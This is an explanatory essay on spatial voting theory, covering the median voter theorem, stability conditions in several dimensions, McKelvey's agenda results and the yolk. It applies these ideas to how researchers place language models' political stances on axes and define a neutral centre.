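# Can a language model's politics be placed on a single axis? Spatial voting theory and the measurement of AI systems

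## What is the spatial model of voting, and how could a language model be placed in it?

The spatial model of voting represents political positions as points in a geometric space. Every possible policy has a location, every voter has a favourite location, and voters like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Economists and political scientists developed the model in the mid-twentieth century to study committees, legislatures and elections. Researchers now use the same geometry for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they report that a system leans left or is near the centre.

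The idea of politics as a line is older than the spatial theory of voting. In the first months of the French Revolution, members of the National Assembly sat beside colleagues who shared their views. Assembly rules barred them from naming one another's factions, so they used "left" and "right" instead, as Hindmoor recounts in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*. People soon spoke of a centre too, and of politics as a line.

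### Issue space and ideal points

The *issue space* has one dimension for each policy question, and every position on those questions is a point in it. With a single question, such as how much a government should spend on defence, the space is a line running from nothing to a great deal. Adding the question of how many immigrants to admit makes it a plane, where each point is a pair of answers. A space with a hundred dimensions, for a hundred questions, can't be drawn, but the same arithmetic applies. A voter's *ideal point* is the position the voter likes best.

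To get from ideal points to votes, the theory needs an assumption about how voters rank everything else. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, distinguishes a weak one from a strong one. Preferences on a line are *single-peaked* if, of any two options on the same side of the ideal point, the voter prefers the nearer. That leaves open what happens across the peak. A voter whose ideal is 4 may still prefer 6 to 3, perhaps because overspending seems less dangerous than underspending. *Euclidean preferences* close the gap: the voter prefers whichever option lies closer in straight-line distance, whatever the direction. For an ideal point x and an option y, with coordinates on d issues, that distance is

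√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²].

If we know a Euclidean voter's ideal point, we can work out which of any two options the voter will choose. This is convenient, but it relies on the strong assumption that every issue has the same weight, so one unit of disagreement about defence counts exactly as much as one unit about immigration.

Even the weaker assumption, that voters have single-peaked preferences, restricts how they can rank candidates. Voters may disagree about which point on the line is best, but they must agree on the order of the points, as Osborne (1995) stresses in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*. If three candidates stand on a line, no such voter ranks the middle one last. A voter who wants a war either fought in full or ended at once, and who likes a limited war least, breaks this rule. If enough voters have preferences like that,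 a single line misrepresents the dispute.

### The median voter theorem

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling modeled two sellers on a street with customers spread evenly along it. He found that a seller who is free to choose a site gains by moving close to the rival. Hotelling used distance as a figure of speech for all sorts of qualities. He wrote that two cider merchants whose ciders differ in sourness face much the same problem, and so do the Republican and Democratic parties, each of which tries to make its platform as much like the other's as it can. He also noted that the model would have three or more dimensions if it included other qualities, such as sweetness. The paper does not include a left-right scale or a median voter.

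The economist Duncan Black proved the median voter theorem in 1948 while studying committees that vote on motions. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on one line, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Political scientists call such an option a *Condorcet winner*.

For example, if five voters have ideal points at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the median, 4, beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Against any option to its right, 4 wins a majority of three because it is closer to the ideal points of the voters at 1, 2 and 4. The voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer it to any option to its left for the same reason.

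With Euclidean preferences, the mean of the five positions, 4.6, loses to 4 by three votes to two, even though it may look like the fairer compromise. This is because the midpoint between the two options is 4.3, and only the voters at 7 and 9 lie above it. How extreme those two voters are doesn't matter. If the voter at 9 moved to 90, the mean would rise to 20.8, but 4 would still beat every other position.

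When preferences are Euclidean, the median voter's ideal point determines the majority's whole ranking of the options, including its first choice. The majority prefers whichever of two options is nearer the median, so option 3 beats option 6 because 3 is nearer to 4. (If preferences are only single-peaked, the voter at 4 still decides between 3 and 6, but an observer can no longer predict that choice from the ideal point alone.) In Miller's phrase, the median voter can "stand in" for the whole electorate. The group ranks options as consistently as one person would, so there is no *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With an even number of voters, the group can have a small interval of winners instead of one. For example, if a sixth voter is at 6, nothing beats any point from 4 to 6.

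Black's result no longer holds in general once candidates can differ along two or more dimensions, as Caplin and Nalebuff note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991).

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) applied the line to party competition. Downs drew a scale from 0 to 100, and assumed that all voters agree on the order of the parties along it and that parties adopt policies only to win office. If most voters are near the middle, a party that starts at 25 and a rival that starts at 75 both move towards 50. Downs also noted that voters at the extremes may stay at home once the parties look alike, and that the parties move apart in an electorate with one cluster at each end. It can be proved that 4 beats every rival in the example, but whether real parties go to the median depends on turnout, how voters are spread along the line and what the parties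 want.

### Turning a language model's output into a point

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It has no vote and may not have anything like a favourite policy, but readers can sort its outputs by the side each one takes. An output's *stance* is the side it takes on one issue, or the fact that it takes none. Stance coding turns stances into numbers.

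The simplest way to find a language model's stance on an issue is to make it vote. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament and instructed each language model to vote for or against every one. With a vote in favour coded as 1 and a vote against as −1, each model's votes form a point in a space of 2,701 dimensions. The real votes of fifteen Dutch parties, coded the same way, give fifteen more points. Each motion on which a model and a party disagree adds 4 to the squared distance between them, so a model that differs from a party on 100 motions lies 20 units away, and the nearest party is the one with the fewest disagreements.

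However, people rarely ask a chatbot to vote on a motion; they usually ask it to write something. *IssueBench* (Röttger and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a model consistently expresses a stance for, against or neutral on a given issue across many realistic writing requests. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy propositions, such as the introduction of an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks and three types of wording (neutral, positive and negative), which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses from six models. A coordinate obtained this way summarises many texts about one issue, so a single odd answer affects it less.

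At this scale, another language model usually reads the texts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three judge models score each short answer on a five-point scale, without being told which system had written it, and used the median of the three scores. As in Black's theorem, no majority of the judges would move that score in either direction along the scale. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used a stricter filter. Two judge models labeled and scored every answer, and the researchers discarded answers whose labels differed and averaged the two scores to get the stance. They also compared the judges with a human coder on 700 answers from a pilot.

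Refusals are hard to code because they have no natural place between "for" and "against". *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports them as a separate rate. Chen and colleagues code an abstention in their Spanish data as 0, halfway between yes and no. In their Dutch data, 0 instead marks a motion on which two parties that later merged had voted differently. The same value can therefore mean that one party took no side or that two parties took opposite sides. Researchers make these coding decisions before they derive an axis.

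In Black's theory, a voter's ideal point comes before the votes and explains them, whereas a language model's "ideal point" is a position that a statistical method assigns to its outputs. This difference is easy to forget when both are plotted on a chart. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading an ideology into patterns in a model's outputs, since these may also come from safety rules, system instructions, the mix of training data or decisions in later training. Machine-learning researchers also use the word "policy" for a system's rule for acting, which has nothing to do with public policy, so "model behaviour" is a safer term.

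### Choosing and measuring

Black used the space to work out which position a majority would support, given each person's ideal point. The median voter theorem is about this problem. Chen and colleagues draw a similar space but use it for measurement, which involves no majority. They take a long list of answers from one party or model and estimate where it stands. The measurement succeeds if somebody who knows only that location can work out most of the answers.

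Someone who calls a language model neutral because it sits at the centre has to measure the model's position and decide which point counts as the centre. The second task is closer to choosing than measuring, because it depends on whose positions count and how they are combined. On a single line, the median voter's position has a real claim to be the centre, since a majority would back it against any alternative. But that does not mean the line measures political positions well, and an accurate map of positions on many issues may contain no point that a majority would back against every alternative.

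The main reason to reduce the map to a line is oversight, which here means an outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or a research group, judging a system's behaviour and tracking it over time from a summary. A regulator won't read 148,302 Swedish texts each time a developer releases a new version. Downs described voters in the same position. Comparing parties on every issue would take them far too long, so they compare ideologies, and treat an ideology as a sample of all the stands on which the parties differ. Downs thought this was rational as long as a party's ideology kept matching what the party did. Parties have a reason to stay consistent in this way, because voters desert parties they find unreliable.

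It is less clear why a language model's stances on different issues would be correlated. They may well be, because the model learned from text by people whose own opinions are correlated. But an overseer who infers a model's stance on prison sentences from its "centre-left" position on a chart is relying on a correlation that someone needs to have checked.

Averaging a model's positions can hide how it leans on individual issues. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, observed that a party's place on Downs's scale may be thought of as the sum or average of its positions on particular issues. Suppose −1 stands for a left-wing stance and +1 for a right-wing one. A model whose texts are balanced on both climate and crime scores 0 on each and averages 0. A model whose texts lean left on climate and right on crime scores −1 and +1, and also averages 0. An overseer who saw only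 the average would judge both models neutral, but a voter who asked each for help with an essay on gang crime would get two quite different essays. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model can be fairly neutral on an abstract left-right scale and still write pro-environmental text about climate and tough-on-crime text about gang violence. In their results, no model had a clear preference for a party, and the stance depended on the issue and the task.

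## When does majority rule have a stable outcome in more than one dimension?

On a line, no majority prefers another point to the median voter's ideal point. With two issues, a majority may prefer some other point to the one that combines the median on each issue. In most electorates, every point in the plane can be defeated by another in a majority vote. The exceptions are electorates in which the voters' ideal points are balanced in a particular way.

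### A median in all directions

Suppose voters with Euclidean preferences choose between two options, y* and z. With two issues, the points equally far from both options form a line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. (With three issues it is a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) Voters on z's side of the line vote for z, and voters on the other side vote for y*, so the option with more voters on its side wins.

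Now write z = y* + ta, where a is a direction (an arrow of length 1) and t is the distance from y* to z. A voter with ideal point X prefers z if

a′(X − y*) > t/2.

The left-hand side is the voter's distance from y* measured along direction a, and t/2 is the distance from y* to the bisector. As z moves closer to y*, the bisector moves closer too, and z gains supporters without losing any. The most dangerous rival in any direction is therefore a tiny step away, and it can win every voter for whom a′(X − y*) is above zero. The point y* survives if those voters make up no more than half the electorate. Since a rival can appear in any direction, y* is unbeaten if and only if

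Pr[a′(X − y*) ≤ 0] ≥ 1/2 for every direction a,

where Pr is the share of voters. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich published this condition in 1972. Such a point is a *median in all directions*, or total median: every line through it leaves at most half the voters strictly on either side.

With one issue, the only directions are left and right, and the condition for a stable outcome reduces to Black's median. With two issues, there are infinitely many directions, each with its own median line, and usually no single point lies on all of them.

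The units of each issue don't affect this condition. If we stretch the defence axis, the voters and the lines move together, so a point that was a median in all directions remains one. The condition therefore still applies if voters care more about defence than about immigration, provided they all weigh the two issues the same way.

### Opposite pairs

The economist Charles Plott found a more visual condition in 1967, and it doesn't need Euclidean preferences. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) lists its assumptions: each voter's satisfaction changes smoothly from point to point, the number of voters is finite, and at most one voter has an ideal point at the proposed equilibrium. If the number of voters is odd, exactly one voter's ideal point must be there, because otherwise any line through the equilibrium that misses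 every ideal point would have to split an odd number of voters evenly.

A voter's *gradient* at a point is the direction in which the voter's satisfaction rises fastest. For a Euclidean voter it points straight at the ideal point. Plott's theorem is that, with an odd number of voters and one of them at the point, the point is stable if and only if the others form pairs whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions. (Plott proved this for small moves away from the point. For Euclidean voters, small moves are the dangerous ones anyway.)

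Pairs are enough because any move that pleases one member of a pair displeases the other. A rival therefore wins at most half of the paired voters, and the voter at the point always votes against it.

They are necessary because a line through the point must have equal numbers of voters on its two sides, except when it passes through a voter. As the line turns around the point, each voter it passes changes sides, so a voter in exactly the opposite direction must change sides at the same moment to keep the numbers equal.

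For example, suppose there are five voters at (0,0), (2,0), (−1,0), (0,3) and (0,−1). The origin is stable because the second and third voters lie in opposite directions from it, and so do the fourth and fifth. The two voters in a pair don't have to be equally far from the origin. The mean of the five positions is (0.2, 0.4), which loses to the origin by three votes to two.

Now move the voter at (0,3) to (1,3). The origin loses to the point (0.25, −0.05):

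| Voter | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (0.25, −0.05) | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.065 | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 3.065 | (0.25, −0.05) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.565 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 9.865 | (0.25, −0.05) |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0.965 | (0.25, −0.05) |

No other point replaces the origin as the stable outcome. With an odd number of voters, a stable point must be some voter's ideal point. But each of the other four voters is at the edge of the group, with everyone else on one side of a line through that voter's ideal point, so the others would all prefer a small move toward their side.

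On a line, a voter could move from 9 to 90 without changing the median. Here, a voter can likewise move straight outwards, from (0, 3) to (0, 300), without making the origin unstable. But any sideways move, however small, does make it unstable. If the voter moves to (0.01, 3), the origin can be beaten, though only by points within about 0.005 of it. When Plott's condition fails, the resulting instability can be large or negligible. Political scientists measure its size with the yolk, the smallest ball that touches every median line.

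Theorists often model an electorate of millions as a continuous distribution, which makes exact pairs awkward to use. McKelvey and colleagues replaced the pairs with cones, which in a plane are wedges with their tips at y*. If voters are Euclidean, y* is stable if and only if every wedge contains the same share of ideal points as the wedge directly opposite. For other smooth, pseudoconcave preferences, the same rule applies to gradients. Earlier work had shown that symmetry in both distance and direction is sufficient, but only the directions need to match, so moderates on one side can balance extremists on the other. Even so, McKelvey and colleagues expected a stable point to be "a rare event".

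Their theorem assumes that no sizeable group has its ideal point exactly at y*. Such a group can make y* stable without any symmetry. If two voters out of five are at y* and the other three surround it in a lopsided triangle, no line through y* has three voters, a majority, strictly on one side. This can also happen in a continuous electorate. If voters are spread evenly over a disc, its middle is stable. Adding a group about 13% as large as the original electorate at a point a tenth of the way from the middle to the edge makes that point stable instead. Survey respondents who tick the middle box on every question would form a group like this, so the design of a questionnaire could produce a stable centre that the public's opinions lack.

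### Voting on one issue at a time

Gerald Kramer observed in 1972 that many institutions decide issue by issue rather than voting on everything at once. In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle argued that this is a source of stability in the US Congress, as *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) recounts. Each committee has its own jurisdiction, and a "germaneness" rule keeps amendments to the subject of the bill. Under such rules, an outcome is stable if its position on each issue is what *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* calls "the majority choice on this dimension", given its positions on the other issues. With Euclidean voters, that is the median position on each issue.

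Political scientists call this outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium* because the rules make it stable. A majority may still prefer a package that changes two issues together, but the rules don't let anyone propose it.

Suppose three legislators have to set spending on defence and education. One wants to spend nothing, one wants to spend 4 on defence and nothing on education, and one wants the reverse. Their ideal points are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). The median is 0 for both programmes, so voting on each programme separately gives (0,0).

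Now suppose they vote first on the total and then on the difference between the two programmes (defence minus education). They want totals of 0, 4 and 4, so the median is 4. They want differences of 0, 4 and −4, so the median is 0. The outcome is a budget of 4 split evenly, or (2,2). Their preferences haven't changed, but they are voting on different questions, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees.

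Congress made a very similar change in 1974. It had been voting on spending requests one at a time, and the total was the sum of what it approved. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act made it set the total first, and many people expected this to reduce deficits. With these three legislators, the reform would have raised spending from 0 to 4. Gershkov and colleagues find that the reform can either increase or decrease the size of the budget.

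Both outcomes can be beaten. In a direct vote, (2,2) beats (0,0) by two to one, with the support of the two legislators who want to spend money. But (2,0) beats (2,2), because it is closer to the preferences of the legislator who wants no spending and the one who wants only defence. And (0,0) completes a majority cycle by beating (2,0), because the legislator who wants only education would rather have no spending than spending on defence alone.

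Rotating the axes produces many more medians than these two. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, worked out the path of the issue-by-issue median as the axes rotate. For these three legislators, it moves from (0,0) to (2,2) along an arc of a circle and returns along another. When the axes are rotated by 30 degrees, it is at about (1.73, 1).

So whether a position is central can depend on how someone defines the issues. Suppose the three legislators are the whole public, and a language model's texts put it at (0,0). The model is at the median on both axes of a chart with one axis for each programme. If the axes are instead total spending and the balance between programmes, the model's total equals the lowest that any legislator wants. Both charts are accurate, but an overseer using the first would call the model central, while one using the second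 would say it favours low spending.

Feld and Grofman give the example of a university department choosing whom to hire. The members might debate candidates' seniority and whether they are theorists or empiricists, or they might debate whether candidates are on the left or the right and whether they ask big or small questions. If each pair of axes describes the candidates equally well, the department can choose a different person depending on which pair it debates. Feld and Grofman suspect that this explains some of the arguing over procedure in faculty meetings.

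The issue-by-issue median is the same for every choice of axes if and only if there is a stable centre, meaning a point that no other point beats in a majority vote. An unbeaten point is a median in every direction, so it is the median on any axes. Conversely, if the issue-by-issue median is the same on all axes, it is a median in every direction and therefore unbeaten.

For the remaining cases, Feld and Grofman prove that all the medians lie within a limited distance of one another, and they expect this distance to shrink as the electorate grows, if it is reasonably symmetric. They write that the effects of choosing the axes are often small and "might be better tolerated than fought". I expect this to reassure an evaluator who takes the centre from thousands of citizens more than one who takes it from a few parties, such as the fifteen Dutch parties in the study by Chen and colleagues. The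 limit on the distance between medians also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of issues.

The mean of the voters' positions stays the same point when the axes are rotated. For the three legislators it is (4/3, 4/3) on the original axes. It isn't stable either, since (1.5, 1) beats it by two to one, and a vote that used the mean would reward legislators for exaggerating their positions. Gershkov and colleagues therefore keep majority voting and ask which axes bring its outcome closest to the mean, the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the voters. In the example this sum is about 21.3 at the mean, 24 at (2, 2) and 32 at (0, 0), so voting on the total first, which gives (2, 2), does better than voting on the original issues, which gives (0, 0). They also prove that if voters' positions on two issues are statistically independent, then under weak conditions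 some other pair of axes does better than the original issues. There is therefore no special reason to define the centre by the questions that seem most natural to ask. Choosing axes this way does require first deciding that the sum of squared distances is the right thing to minimise.

One reply is that people may think in terms of particular axes, which an analyst isn't free to rotate. *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (Humphreys and Laver, 2009) considers voters with "city-block" preferences, who judge distance by adding up the differences on each issue, as a taxi driver adds up the blocks in each direction on a street grid. For these voters, the issue-by-issue median can be stable in any number of dimensions, and no other point can be.

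If the three legislators add up their differences on defence and education, no alternative beats (0,0), so that point is stable. If they instead add up their differences on the total of the two and the balance between them, the stable point is (2,2). City-block preferences can therefore produce a stable centre, but finding it requires knowing which axes the voters use. Humphreys and Laver report that the few studies of political judgement tend to favour city-block over Euclidean distance, but they regard the matter as open.

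### Which electorates have a stable centre?

Majority rule has a stable outcome when the electorate is symmetric. If ideal points follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several issues), then positions along any direction also follow a bell curve around the mean. Half the voters lie on each side, so the mean is a median in all directions, even if opinions on different issues are correlated. An even spread over a disc or a rectangle also has a stable centre, as does any distribution in which every group has a mirror image of equal size on the opposite side of the centre. Three equal blocs at the corners of a triangle have no stable centre, however large they are.

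A finite electorate drawn from a symmetric distribution is almost never exactly symmetric itself. If 1,000 people are drawn from a normal distribution, a given line through its mean will typically have a dozen or so more than 500 of them on one side. A small majority would therefore prefer to move policy away from the mean in some directions.

*The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) sums up what theorists know about such random electorates. The probability of a stable point is zero with two issues and an odd number of voters, and also with three or more issues (leaving aside an electorate of two people). Balanced electorates, like the five voters above, are still possible even though the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

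The exception is an even number of voters in two dimensions. Suppose five voters are at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth is at its centre. No two corners lie in opposite directions from the centre, so the voters can't be paired as Plott described. But any line through the centre has at most three of the six voters on either side, one short of a majority. The sixth voter's position is therefore stable, and it remains so if all six voters move a little.

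Tovey shows that the chance of a stable point falls quickly as the number of voters grows. Except in very small electorates, a stable point has to be some voter's ideal point. A line rotated around that point must meet the other voters alternately on one half and then the other, because meeting two in a row on the same half would leave a majority on one side of the line. For 2m voters, the probability that any voter satisfies this condition is at most 2 × m!/mᵐ. Four voters always have a stable point, but the upper bound falls to about 19% for eight voters, 3% for twelve (Tovey's text has 2%, but the formula gives 3%) and less than 0.1% for twenty.

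Other theorists reached similar conclusions without assuming Euclidean preferences. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that in a space of several issues, the conditions economists had proposed for avoiding majority cycles rule out "even a very modest degree of heterogeneity of tastes". Rubinstein (1979), in *A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium*, described the set of societies with a stable outcome as nowhere dense, which means that close to any such society there is a whole region of societies without one. McKelvey proved in the 1970s that where no stable point exists, a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere in the space.

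Stability is easier to get if a rival needs more than a bare majority to win. In an electorate with no particular structure, the share needed to guarantee stability grows with the number of issues d. A rival must need more than d/(d + 1) of the votes, which is two thirds for two issues and 99% for ninety-nine. Caplin and Nalebuff found a limit that doesn't grow with the number of issues, provided the electorate is large and its density is log-concave, as it is for a normal distribution or an even spread over any convex shape. Any line or hyperplane through the mean of such an electorate leaves at least 1/e of the voters, about 37%, on each side. No rival can therefore win more than about 63% against the mean, so the mean is stable under a 64% rule.

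Majority rule can also have a stable outcome when voters are reluctant to change. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, study voters who abandon the status quo only for something clearly better. Their theorem implies that, with two issues, a stable point exists if every voter requires an alternative to be at least 14% closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. A 30% requirement is enough for any number of issues.

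Both results help explain why real assemblies don't change policy at every vote. They are less useful for finding a neutral position, because a rule that stops small majorities from replacing the mean usually stops them from replacing many nearby points too.

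## What happens when there is no stable centre?

If every policy loses to some other policy, a majority can replace the current one, another majority can replace its successor, and so on. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows how far such a series of votes can go. If voters have Euclidean preferences over two or more issues and no point is unbeaten, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

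### An agenda that leads far away

The three legislators again have ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), but the coordinates now stand for changes to the defence and education budgets, so negative numbers are cuts. One legislator wants no change, one wants 4 more for defence, and one wants 4 more for education. Someone who controls the agenda starts from (1,1) and puts four proposals to the vote, each against the winner of the previous vote. The table gives the squared distance from each legislator's ideal point.

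| Policy | No change (0,0) | Defence (4,0) | Education (0,4) | Who prefers it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 16.82 | 9.62 | 9.62 | Defence, education |
| (−2.8, 2.9) | 16.25 | 54.65 | 9.05 | No change, education |
| (1.0, 6.7) | 45.89 | 53.89 | 8.29 | Defence, education |
| (1.0, −6.6) | 44.56 | 52.56 | 113.36 | No change, defence |

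Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and the legislature ends up cutting education by 6.6, although none of its members wants to cut anything. All three prefer the starting point, (1,1), to this outcome, so they could vote unanimously to return to it in a fifth vote.

Each step uses a *median line*, which has no more than half the voters strictly on either side. With three legislators, the line through any two of their ideal points is a median line. The agenda setter finds the mirror image of the current policy in one of these lines and proposes a point just short of it. The two legislators on the line are equally far from the current policy and its mirror image, so they slightly prefer the proposal to the current policy. For example, the mirror image of (1,1) in the line through the defence and education legislators is (3,3), so the setter proposes (2.9, 2.9). The mirror image of that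 point in the line through the education legislator and the third legislator is (−2.9, 2.9), so the setter next proposes (−2.8, 2.9).

If all median lines met at one point, reflecting the policy in any of them would leave it as far from that point as before, and stopping short of the full reflection would bring it closer, so the setter could not move it outwards. When the lines don't all meet, the current policy and the middle of the electorate are on the same side of at least one line, and reflecting the policy in that line moves it further out. The setter can repeat this until the policy is so far out that a majority prefers the setter's real target, whatever that is.

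*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) dropped the Euclidean assumption. It assumes only that voters' satisfaction changes continuously from point to point and that no two voters have identical preferences in any neighbourhood. Under these conditions, a path generally exists between almost any two points, including points like (1.0, −6.6) that every voter likes less than some alternative.

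### Schofield's theorem and Banks's correction

Norman Schofield's 1978 result, often combined with McKelvey's as a single "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", concerns policies that move continuously, with a majority in favour of each tiny move. McKelvey's agenda instead jumps back and forth across the space. This difference matters a lot when there are two issues. A majority that is pulling the policy towards its median line stops supporting further movement once the policy gets there, so the policy can't jump over the line. Miller explains that this essentially confines a continuous path to the area between the voters' ideal points, which in the example is the triangle.

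Continuous paths are harder to confine when there are more issues. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that voters with smooth preferences almost always lack an unbeaten point once there are two issues for an odd number of voters, or three for an even number. These are the same thresholds as for the random electorates above. With one more issue, there are cycles arbitrarily close to every policy.

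Jeffrey Banks later found an error in proofs by Schofield and in McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core*. The proofs were meant to establish how many issues it takes before unbeaten points disappear, except in contrived electorates. Saari's *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (1997) worked out the correct numbers. They agree with Schofield's thresholds of two and three for simple majority rule, but can differ when a larger majority is required. If a proposal needs 30 votes out of 35, McKelvey and Schofield's formula implies that unbeaten points vanish at 26 issues, whereas Saari shows that they can still exist there. The error doesn't affect McKelvey's agenda, which starts from an electorate that has no unbeaten point.

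### From a path to chaos

McKelvey proved that a path exists. The political scientist William Riker drew a much larger conclusion from results like this one. He argued that if outcomes depend so heavily on institutions and on who manipulates them, talking about what the majority wants means little. Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, complained that the theorems had caused "much mischief". Ingham (2013) thinks that critics have overstated the case against Riker's premise, but that Riker drew the wrong lesson from it. Ingham argues that cycles are a bigger problem for theories like Riker's, which give ordinary citizens a limited role, than for theories in which citizens decide policy themselves.

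A path could exist without anybody following it. To lead the three legislators to (1.0, −6.6), the setter has to know all their ideal points and be free to make any number of proposals, however different from one another. The legislators also have to treat every vote as if it were the last. The legislator who wants no change accepts (−2.8, 2.9) because it is 0.07 units closer to their ideal point than (2.9, 2.9), but the next vote moves the policy from 4.0 to 6.8 units away. A legislator who had experienced this once would probably vote more carefully the second time.

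### The yolk

The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line (with three or more issues, the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane). If there is a stable centre, all median lines pass through it and the yolk has a radius of zero. For the three legislators, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. Its centre is at about (1.17, 1.17) and its radius r is also about 1.17.

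Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, used the yolk to work out how much an agenda setter can achieve. A policy always beats any other that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre, where r is the yolk's radius. One vote can therefore move the policy outwards by at most 2r, and k votes by at most 2kr. In the example, 2r is 2.34, and the successive distances from the centre are 0.2, 2.4, 4.3, 5.5 and 7.8. Moving that far outwards required at least four votes. If r had been 0.1, it would have required at least 38.

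Moving policy inwards is much easier, because a setter can get from any starting policy to any point closer to the yolk's centre in one or two votes, however small the yolk is. Majority rule therefore tends strongly to move policy towards the middle, even when no policy there is stable.

A rule against large changes strengthens this pull, because a policy can move far outwards only by jumping across the middle to the other side. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect when r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy. One vote can still move a policy 2 units outwards if it starts 2 units from the middle, but only 0.58 units if it starts 10 units away, and 0.2 if it starts 30 units away.

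So how chaotic majority rule can be depends on how large the yolk is compared with the spread of opinion. Hand-drawn examples tend to exaggerate the yolk's relative size because they have only three or five voters. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, collected simulations with voters scattered at random over a square with sides of 10. The yolk's average radius was 0.66 for 25 voters, 0.44 for 75 and about 0.175 for 700 to 1,000. In a single simulation with 2,001 voters, it was about 0.10. In large electorates of this kind, quadrupling the number of voters roughly halves the radius.

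Tovey proved that the yolk's radius shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, if they are drawn at random from a *centred* distribution, one with a point that is a median in every direction. Three equal blocs at the corners of a triangle have no such point, so their yolk stays the same size however many voters they contain.

Polarisation is the more realistic worry. Miller placed 435 voters in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, to resemble the US House of Representatives. Nearly all the median lines cross in a small area midway between the clusters, but at least one runs down the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk has to touch that line too, so it is large and sits against the larger cluster. If one member moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would flip to the other side. An evaluator who judged a language model's neutrality by the centre of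 such a legislature would have to move the neutral point when that one seat changed hands.

The yolk's radius also determines how reluctant or imprecise voters must be for stability to return. *The Instability of Instability* (Tovey, 1991) considers voters who support a change only if it brings policy closer to their ideal point by some minimum amount. If this minimum is greater than the radius, an unbeaten point exists in a large enough electorate. In a centred population, the radius shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, so any minimum above zero is eventually enough.

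*Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) treats each voter's ideal point as a ball, because the voter's position may be uncertain. Under majority rule, once the balls are as large as the yolk, no rival policy is certain to beat the yolk's centre. So if a survey locates citizens' opinions only to within a distance larger than the yolk's radius, it can't identify any particular policy that a majority would prefer to the centre, although one probably exists.

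Some theorists also use the yolk's centre to predict where politics will settle. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, imagine a society whose members all sit on a left-right line until a new group raises a second issue. The group is most at risk of exclusion if it is neutral between left and right. It may then pull the centre straight up off the line, further from every existing voter, so they would all vote to exclude it. The group can avoid this by siding with the left or the right, which brings the centre closer to some of the existing voters.

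### Voters who look ahead

British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last. The proposal that survives the earlier votes must then beat the status quo to pass, so the whole agenda can move policy outwards by at most 2r. If (1,1) is the status quo, the trick above fails, because (1.0, −6.6) would lose the final vote by three to zero.

Even if the status quo enters first, voters who know the whole agenda can vote strategically, which political scientists call *sophisticated voting*. Suppose the setter announces that (−2.8, 2.9) will face the status quo (1,1), and that the winner will face (2.9, 2.9). The legislator who wants no change much prefers (1,1) to (−2.8, 2.9). But (1,1) would lose the second vote to (2.9, 2.9), and (−2.8, 2.9) would win it. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is (−2.8, 2.9) or (2.9, 2.9), so this legislator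 reluctantly joins the education legislator in voting for (−2.8, 2.9).

Foresight didn't keep the outcome inside the triangle, but it does limit how far the setter can go. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, if voters are sophisticated and the agenda is fixed in advance, a setter can't obtain any policy that the status quo *covers*. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. A policy always covers any other that is more than 4r further than it is from the yolk's centre. Starting from (1,1), the setter therefore can't get further than 4.9 from the centre, however long the agenda, which rules out both (1.0, 6.7) and (1.0, −6.6).

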